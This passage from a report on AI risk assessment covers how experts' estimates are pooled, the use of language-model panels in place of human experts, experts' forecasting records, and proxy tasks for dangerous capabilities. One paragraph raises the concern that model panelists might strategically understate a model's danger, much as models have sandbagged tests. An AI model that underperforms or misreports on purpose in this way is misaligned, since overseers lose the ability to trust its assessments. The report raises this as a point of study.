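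Because the fraud is broken down into steps, different panels can estimate different steps. Bank specialists could estimate the chance of moving the money, with seed questions about blocked transfers, while people who study persuasion estimate the chance that a call succeeds. Separate panels also ease a shortage of qualified experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists discussed this shortage. Participants thought that useful estimates require both deep knowledge of the field and an understanding of AI development, and that few people have both. Some suggested generalist forecasters with good records as a partial substitute, though it is unclear whether their skill extends to such technical questions.

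Even good seed questions can go out of date. Experts who correctly answer questions about last year's models may still misjudge a new kind of model. If none of the available questions resembles the new capability, weighting experts equally is easier to defend than weighting them by their scores on irrelevant questions.

### Three ways to pool the same answers

The experts' estimates of 5, 10 and 40 percent give different results depending on the rule used to combine them. The plain average is 18.3 percent. Averaging makes sense when the organizers have no good reason to prefer one expert's picture of the threat, because if each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct probability that the next attempt succeeds. It also gives weight to a lone high estimate, which is useful when that expert may have noticed a danger the others missed.

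The second rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three estimates correspond to odds of 0.053, 0.111 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.157, which converts back to a probability of about 13.6 percent. This rule suits experts who have seen much the same evidence and whose errors are as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a test result doubles each expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, whereas the odds from the plain average rise only about 1.8 times. However, one estimate close to zero can pull the pooled estimate down sharply. If the bank specialist said 0.1 percent instead of 5, the pooled estimate would fall to about 4 percent, while the plain average would fall only to 16.7 percent.

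The weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give (0.6 × 5) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 40) = 10 percent. This weighted average is the best choice if the seed questions were relevant and numerous enough to show real differences in skill. The case for it is weak here because all three experts passed the 0.05 mark, yet the method gave one of them six times the weight of another.

Cooke's model also combines the experts' whole distributions, whereas IDEA usually averages their low, middle and high values. Averaging the values is simpler, but Cooke and colleagues found that it increases prediction error, especially with equal weights. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge similar evidence but keep averaging the values because participants understand the method and it requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

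If the developer had decided to add safeguards at 15 percent, only the plain average of the three rules would have triggered them. The organizers should therefore choose the rule before they see the answers, or they may pick the one that gives the result they want. They should also publish the individual estimates next to the pooled figure, as Hemming and colleagues recommend. Three experts who all said 18 percent would produce almost the same average as these three, but a decision-maker should treat the two panels differently. The experts may disagree because of a specific assumption. If the investigator expects the model to collect gift cards and the bank specialist thought only of transfers, the developer needs to settle which routes count before pooling their estimates.

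### NUREG-1150

The best-known model for a large elicitation is NUREG-1150, a 1990 report on severe accident risks at five American nuclear power plants. A review committee had criticized an earlier reactor study, from 1975, which also lacked a full analysis of its uncertainties. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* explains that the new study's formal process was a response to that criticism and to a later committee's comments on a draft. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) sets out the principles of the process, which included choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to recognize biases and documenting the results completely.

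According to Lorenz and Fritz, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. Few AI developers could do that for each new model, but developers could divide the work as the study did. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, gave the most important issues to panels of outside experts and had project staff judge other important ones using a similar process. In the fraud assessment, outside experts could estimate the chance of moving the money, which is the step that most limits success, and staff could estimate how often the model finds suitable targets. Outside experts matter most on the questions that decide the outcome, because a company's employees have a stake in the answer. The same concern applies to Anthropic's survey of its own staff about a research threshold. The NRC has since developed general guidance on elicitation, in which Xing and Morrow draw on three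 pilot studies.

### Replacing the panel with language models

Lorenz and Fritz tried to remove most of the cost of a Delphi study by having language models fill every role. Five copies of a model receive the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons. Another copy acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary, and the five then revise their estimates. Repeating the SaferAI ransomware elicitation this way took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

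The researchers tested the panel's accuracy on three hacking benchmarks by hiding one AI agent's success rate, showing the panel the other agents' results and asking it to estimate the missing figure. The two models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. The panelists' plausible ranges were less reliable, containing the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

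These results are weaker evidence about new capabilities than they appear. The benchmark tests used a single round, so they don't show whether the Delphi process of feedback and revision helps. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which agents were being tested. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. Experts can't rely on a model's reputation in this way when the ability is new. On the largest benchmark, the biggest error occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the situation an assessor of a new capability faces.

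Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three expert studies with GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 in place of the human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how much AI would help attackers develop malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel and Opus 4.1 within 12.8. In the ransomware study, the models tracked the human estimates of probabilities well but not of counts. The baseline was 10 criminal groups, and the median human estimate for the most capable AI was 30, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. In the third study, on melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming were about half the human figure.

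One disagreement came from an ambiguous question. The ransomware worksheet listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30 percent chance that a victim pays. The question was about the size of a ransom when a victim pays, but four of the five panelists on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The fifth Opus panelist read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, that panelist lowered its answer to $275,000. The feedback had led the only panelist with the correct reading to abandon it, as a meeting might have done. With clearer wording, every panelist started within 6 percent of $550,000.

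A panel of personas also provides less independent judgment than its size suggests. Before feedback, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these gaps shrank to 0.5 and 4.4 points. If five panelists' errors have a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), averaging their estimates reduces error about as much as averaging 1.1 independent estimates. Agreement within the panel is therefore poor evidence that the panel is right, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round differences and disagreement between models instead. Even different models may share mistakes if they were trained on similar text.

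Jackson and colleagues raise a further objection, which they call epistemic circularity. The models making the estimates are built much like the models under assessment, and their answers could become biased or strategic as they grow more capable and better at recognizing evaluations. A model might deliberately understate its own danger, or that of a closely related model, much as models have sandbagged tests. Using models from several developers and hiding which system is under assessment would reduce this risk but not remove it. Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues do not reject simulated ones, but they call for validation and human oversight, and note that policymakers may distrust the results even where the models do well.

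Simulated panels are easier to justify when people will check the work. The fraud developer could run one before recruiting human experts, to see which questions the simulated panelists misread and which estimates change the total enough to be worth the experts' time. It should not rely on the panel alone to decide whether the model needs safeguards.

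## How accurate experts have been about AI capabilities

Experts can follow a sound procedure and still be wrong, so how far to trust them depends partly on their record. AI capabilities have usually arrived earlier than experts expected, but in two controlled trials experts overestimated how much existing models helped people. There is almost no record of how accurate their estimates of catastrophic harm are, because such events are rare and most of the forecast periods have not ended.

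### When a capability will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability.

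One of these levels was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about solving problems in lab experiments. Another was enabling half of all nonexperts to make live influenza virus. The experts also considered two safeguards for that case. AI companies would keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

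| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of nonexperts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, made the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8 percent. The forecast was wrong by more than five years, though a high score on a written test does not establish that a model can help a novice in a laboratory.

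Forecasters made similar mistakes about other subjects. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes. On four questions about AI progress in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent. The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting green hydrogen to be cheaper and machines to capture more carbon dioxide from the air than turned out to be the case.

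The largest error was about mathematical research. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

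Even forecasts for the next few months have been too low. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

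Other forecasters have expected progress to be faster than it was. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. They had expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. By November 2026, however, at least one part of the scenario looked too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the same group calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later.

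Overall, experts' dates have more often been too late than too early. But many of these forecasts came due during the same period of unusually fast progress, which began in 2024, so they are not independent tests. Subtracting five years from every forecast date would have given the right answer for virology but a badly wrong one for software repairs.

### What an existing model can do

Someone assessing a dangerous capability usually has a finished model to judge, so experts' errors about what AI can do now matter more than their errors about when it will gain an ability. The best evidence of errors about current ability is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial at METR. The researchers recruited 16 software developers to complete 246 real tasks in large projects where they had worked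 for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts did worse, even though they were paid for accuracy. Economists predicted a 39 percent reduction and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent.

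The developers' predictions of how long individual tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of the AI. The setting favored the humans, because they knew their projects well and those projects had demanding quality standards. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might save time in smaller or less familiar projects.

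METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. The intervals run from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for the returning developers, and from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for the new ones, so neither result rules out zero effect.

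These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for that reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusal more likely. People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long they spent on each task.

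The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to newer tools, and METR now thinks that AI speeds up these developers. The finding that people misjudged the tools of early 2025 still stands, and the follow-up cannot show whether they judge newer ones better. Respondents to a later METR survey (2026) reported a median speedup of three times. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in the value of their work of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, so specialists in measuring AI's effects still dispute how much it already increases output.

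Forecasters also overestimated AI's help in biology. The organization Active Site ran the laboratory trial with 153 novices that found no significant benefit from models available in mid-2025. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

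| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five successful novices in one group and four in the other, which is too few to detect a small benefit from AI. But the success rate with AI was far below the 27 percent that the median forecaster expected. The forecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed with only the internet, so they misjudged the novices as well as the models.

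The virology test suggests that experts can underestimate existing models, even though these trials might suggest the opposite. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) notes that GPT-4o, an older model than o3, matched the median virologist on that test. Forecasters who expected AI to match the best team only after 2030 may therefore have underestimated the models of the time. The direction of the error may depend on the task, since people underestimated models' scores on a written test but overestimated how much models would help people with practical work. With only two trials, both using models from 2025, this pattern is a hypothesis and too tentative to use for correcting estimates.

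### How much harm will follow

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the largest recent collection of expert opinion on AI harms, a three-round Delphi study that Saeri, Graham and colleagues carried out in late 2025 and published in June 2026. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks, including privacy loss, false information, environmental harm, unemployment, cyberattacks and the dangerous capabilities of AI systems themselves. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the following five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

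The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments continued as usual. The average estimate was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0 percent for the centralization of power and 16.6 percent for competition between developers or states. Assuming practical measures to reduce the risks, the experts still put all 24 above 5 percent and five above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks as well as dangerous capabilities.

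Nobody can score these estimates before late 2030, and scoring will be difficult even then. A single catastrophe, or its absence, would be weak evidence about whether 21 percent was the right figure. The categories overlap, so a biological weapon made with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Judges would have to decide whether AI had caused a financial crisis or the collapse of a democracy, and whether the world had continued "as usual" or had adopted the measures. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures summarize belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Their 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, reflects how precisely they measured the panel's average opinion, so a larger panel would narrow the interval without making the opinion more accurate.

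The estimates are easier to check as a set. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six at least a 5 percent chance, which implies that, on average, at least two would cause one. If the risks were independent, the chance that none did would be at most 11 percent. They are not independent, so the chance could be higher, but five years without any catastrophe would still be some evidence that the panel had been too pessimistic.

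Forecasts of rarer harms are almost impossible to check by waiting. Suppose the true yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic has risen from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, as the median biology expert thought it would if AI matched the virologists. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would fall only from 97 to 86 percent, so a decade without one would barely help anyone decide between the two estimates.

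People also seem not to hold firm views about how capability relates to harm. In the 2025 biology study, the median expert gave a higher risk if AI passed the written test than if it enabled half of all nonexperts to make influenza virus, although the second ability is much closer to an epidemic. By the time Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters, o3 had already matched the best virologists on that test, yet the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent, the same as the earlier baseline. An assessor who relied on the earlier panel's conditional forecast would have expected a figure closer to 1.5 percent, though the two panels and their questions differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

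When the forecasters learned how little AI had helped the novices, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates of the probability of an outbreak, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. There is no outcome against which to check whether the new estimates were more accurate. Todd points out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, even though they underestimated its abilities. This is a reason not to assume that an error about capability leads to an equal error about its consequences, but it is of little help in assessing rare disasters. The evidence on catastrophic harm shows no consistent direction of error.

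### What makes estimates more accurate

METR's trial gives limited support to the idea that time spent using a model makes people better at judging its capabilities. The developers' forecasts were closer to the truth than the outside experts' but still had the wrong sign, and the developers barely changed their minds after using the tools. None of them did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison to learn from. Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Experience is more likely to help if people record a prediction and then see a measured result.

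Forecasters with good records were the most accurate in predicting the results of the laboratory trial, and virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did worse than experts on the AI questions, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. In both cases the forecasters expected less from AI than the experts did, which was correct about the novices in the trial and wrong about the benchmarks in the tournament. It is therefore unclear how much of the forecasters' accuracy came from skill and how much from a general tendency to expect little change.

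Combining forecasts has better support. The median forecast in the tournament was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But it did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was also unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so an assessor cannot use a good record of forecasting benchmarks to decide whose estimate of the chance of a catastrophe to believe.

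Short-range questions are useful mainly because they expose mistakes early. Todd had forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 40 percent a year sooner. He realized he had underweighted the recent acceleration, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasting programs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that their skill at conditional ones is an open problem. Risk assessments depend on conditional questions, such as how much the danger would grow if a developer released a model.

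There is very little evidence on how accurate experts have been about new dangerous capabilities. It includes a written virology test, one laboratory trial and a software trial that did not involve a dangerous capability. No study has scored a large set of expert estimates of whether particular models could carry out real attacks from start to finish.

An assessor of the fraud model should therefore be wary of adjusting the 11 percent estimate for expert bias. The assessor might double it to 22 percent because of the benchmark forecasts, or halve it to about 5 percent because of the two trials, but the record does not justify either change. The developer could instead ask each expert how many of 50 volunteers will agree to pay in simulated calls, and then run the calls. If the experts expect 25 and only 10 agree, the probability for the conversation step falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the overall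 estimate falls to about 4 percent. The developer would also learn which experts predicted that step most accurately.

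## Safe stand-in tasks and early signs

A proxy task stands in for a dangerous or costly one, as the simulated calls to volunteers stand in for defrauding strangers. A pass is alarming only if a model that can do the safe task can probably do the dangerous one too. For a failure to be reassuring, a model that can't do the safe task must also be unable to do the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a model might reach the dangerous outcome by an unexpected route, without being able to do the safe task, so failing the proxy would no longer support a claim of safety.

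### Four kinds of proxy task

Some proxies keep the structure of the dangerous task but remove the harm. For example, novices can try to produce a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools. The assessor infers that anyone who completes the harmless version could complete the real one, because the steps are the same.

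That inference overstates the danger if the test removes real obstacles. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, notes that a well-run trial gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. The inference can also understate the danger if the test is harder than the real task. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), the programs a model wrote for a laboratory robot worked more often on the real robot than in a simulation, and all three real experiments succeeded. The researchers suspect that the model did not always check its work in the simulation. In the laboratory, they kept showing it the error messages until the program ran.

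A component test covers one step of the dangerous task, usually one that stops most people today. If the model fails at a necessary step, the whole attempt should fail. But the step may not be necessary. If the fraud model failed every transfer in a mock banking system, it would look harmless, but it could still collect gift cards in about 7 percent of attempts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2). The Frontier Model Forum adds that attackers can combine models with different strengths, using one for a step that another fails.

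New technology can also remove a bottleneck. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments that carry them out. Such laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on skill, although people still built AutoDNA, restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. A component test can also overstate the danger, because a model that passes one step may fail at the next. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan a common laboratory procedure, but does not directly measure whether their plans improve lab results.

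Knowledge tests ask the model written questions, on the assumption that it can pass on what it knows to a user. They are quick and easy to repeat, but they overstate the danger when the user cannot apply the answers or recognize the wrong ones. They may also use tidier material than real work provides. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test built on raw experimental data, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. But a test that allows only one answer to each question can understate what a determined person would get from several models over many hours.

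A precursor capability is an ability expected to appear before the dangerous one and so warn of it. It doesn't have to be part of the dangerous task. For the fraud model, a precursor might be persuading strangers to answer a long telephone survey. If the model can't do that, the developer infers that it is still some way from persuading them to send money. This test gives a false alarm if models become good at surveys but stay bad at fraud. It misses the danger if a model learns to defraud people without first becoming good at surveys, perhaps because it takes less skill to frighten people into paying than to keep them interested in a survey.

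Assessors usually combine several kinds of proxy because each kind can mislead. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* lists abilities that may indicate a model could help non-experts create a biological threat, from expert-level scientific reasoning to running research projects on its own. It advises considering these abilities together, since a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive.

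### The usual workflow and its hidden assumption

From the published safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Barnett and Thiergart reconstruct the procedure developers use to catch dangers in future models. Applied to telephone fraud, it has five steps:

1. **Threat.** The developer works out how a future model could cause harm, here by running frauds without human help.
2. **Precursors.** It identifies abilities that should appear first, such as keeping strangers on the telephone and getting them to cooperate.
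3. **Proxy tasks.** It designs safe tests of those abilities, such as the survey calls.
4. **Trial.** It tries to get the model to succeed at the tests.
5. **Response.** If the model succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until it has taken sufficient precautions.

The procedure works only if the precursor appears early enough for the developer to notice and act. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart describe how this can go wrong. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the time between tests, so that a model lacks both at one test and has both at the next. The two abilities may also arrive together because they share a cause. A better training method could make a model more persuasive in both surveys and frauds, and a new prompting method could do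 the same for a model the developer has already tested. Or the dangerous ability may appear without the expected precursor.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers cannot currently justify the assumption, because nobody can predict how large the gap is or be sure that one exists. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, and to halt development if the defense is inadequate.

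Virology is one case where a warning came early. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored most expert virologists on a written test by April 2025, but a trial that summer found no significant effect of AI on whether novices completed the core laboratory work. This shows only that a gap between test scores and practical help existed for those models and for novices. Developers can't infer from it how long the gap will last, or whether fraud will follow the same pattern.

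### Setting a safety margin

A developer that accepts the assumption still has to decide how early to act. It can set an alert level below the level it considers dangerous, leaving enough room for the progress that models will make before safeguards are ready:

alert level = danger level − rate of progress × (time between tests + time to respond)

Suppose the developer wants safeguards in place before the fraud model's success rate reaches 15 percent. Its models have been gaining 1 percentage point a month, it tests every three months, and it needs two months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert level at one test, gains 3 points before the next, and gains 2 more while the developer builds the safeguards. The alert level should therefore be 10 percent, and the current estimate of 10.8 percent already exceeds it.

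The alert level depends heavily on the assumed growth in the success rate. If the rate doubles every four months instead of rising steadily, the alert level falls to about 6 percent. Chance also affects the measurement. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would succeed five times or fewer in about 6 percent of tests with 100 simulated attempts each. To keep the risk of missing such a model below 5 percent, the developer would have to raise the alarm at five successes instead of ten.

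If progress sped up to a steady 2 points a month, the margin would double to 10 points and the alert level would fall to 5 percent. If the developer built the safeguards in advance, it would need to allow only for the three months between tests and could set the alert at 9 percent. One of the people who ran the laboratory trial recommends preparing safeguards early for the same reason in an essay on its lessons (METR, 2026), since recent filters for biological and chemical requests probably took months to develop.

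Fast progress also makes old results unreliable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The task was harmless, but a developer that had measured only how much the older model helped people would have underestimated the newer one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time and leaving a margin for better prompting and tools, which often improve rapidly after a model's release.

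Trials with people are too slow to run on every model. Developers typically have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and according to METR, four leading models came out while the eight-week laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the roughly $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions. But it took four people more than a year, and finding staff who could run it was harder than finding the money. The METR essay proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the faster benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. This works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do for a model that people have downloaded.

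### Measuring how similar two tasks are

Researchers usually rely on opinion to decide whether a proxy resembles the dangerous task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring the resemblance. In their example, experts rate every task on 18 dimensions, such as its complexity, the knowledge of chemistry or programming it requires, the tools it needs and how easily others could detect it. A formula turns the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be for the result on one to predict the result on the other.

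The proposal sets a condition for using a proxy. It must first predict results on tasks within a chosen range of similarity with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. Only then may assessors extend its results to less similar tasks, including the dangerous one. R² compares a set of predictions with always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

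A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average. "Out-of-sample" means that researchers calculate the value on data they did not use to build the prediction, so that they don't mistake a lucky fit for success.

A proxy with an R² of 0.25 reduces the average squared error by a quarter, but it reduces the typical error, the square root of that average, by only 13 percent. Suppose success rates on a group of fraud-like tasks typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points. A proxy that just met the condition would cut the typical error to about 17 points. If it predicted an 11 percent success rate for the real fraud, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 28 percent. The developer's 15 percent threshold lies well inside that range.

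Researchers can check the proxy only against tasks that are safe enough to run, so they have to assume that the relationship also holds for a dangerous task outside the range they tested. A proxy could predict results well across harmless sales calls and surveys but fail for fraud, where victims become suspicious and banks intervene.

Vaccaro and colleagues set a lower threshold in their appendix: a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. This corresponds to an R² of only about 0.06 and reduces the typical prediction error by about 3 percent. Researchers would need about 62 pairs of tasks to statistically distinguish even this correlation from zero, but the paper's review lists nine public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks, only one of which released its data.

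The numbers in the worked example are presented as illustrations, and some would be unsafe to use. A biology proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88 percent chance of being valid, but the same curve gives a proxy with zero similarity a 68 percent chance. The similarity formula also needs correcting, because doubling the weight of every dimension halves the score even though the tasks haven't changed.

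The proposal would still improve on current practice if researchers published their ratings and each proxy's track record, because others could then see where an inference had failed before. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores. A developer could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast is worrying. This would also require many more trials than anyone has run.

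### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

The best evidence on how far a proxy can mislead comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of Active Site's trial with 153 novices. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals and safety training but no laboratory instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

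The two groups completed all three core tasks at similarly low rates (6.6 percent with the internet alone and 5.2 percent with AI), but AI seemed more useful for some parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

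The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That rules out a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect.

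Written tests gave a very different impression of much the same models. According to METR, o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and computer-based problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. Accuracy on questions and completion of laboratory tasks are different measures, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. But an assessor who had seen only the written results would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory.

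One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice and demonstration and can't easily put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices could not recognize wrong answers or ask good follow-up questions, while experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language.

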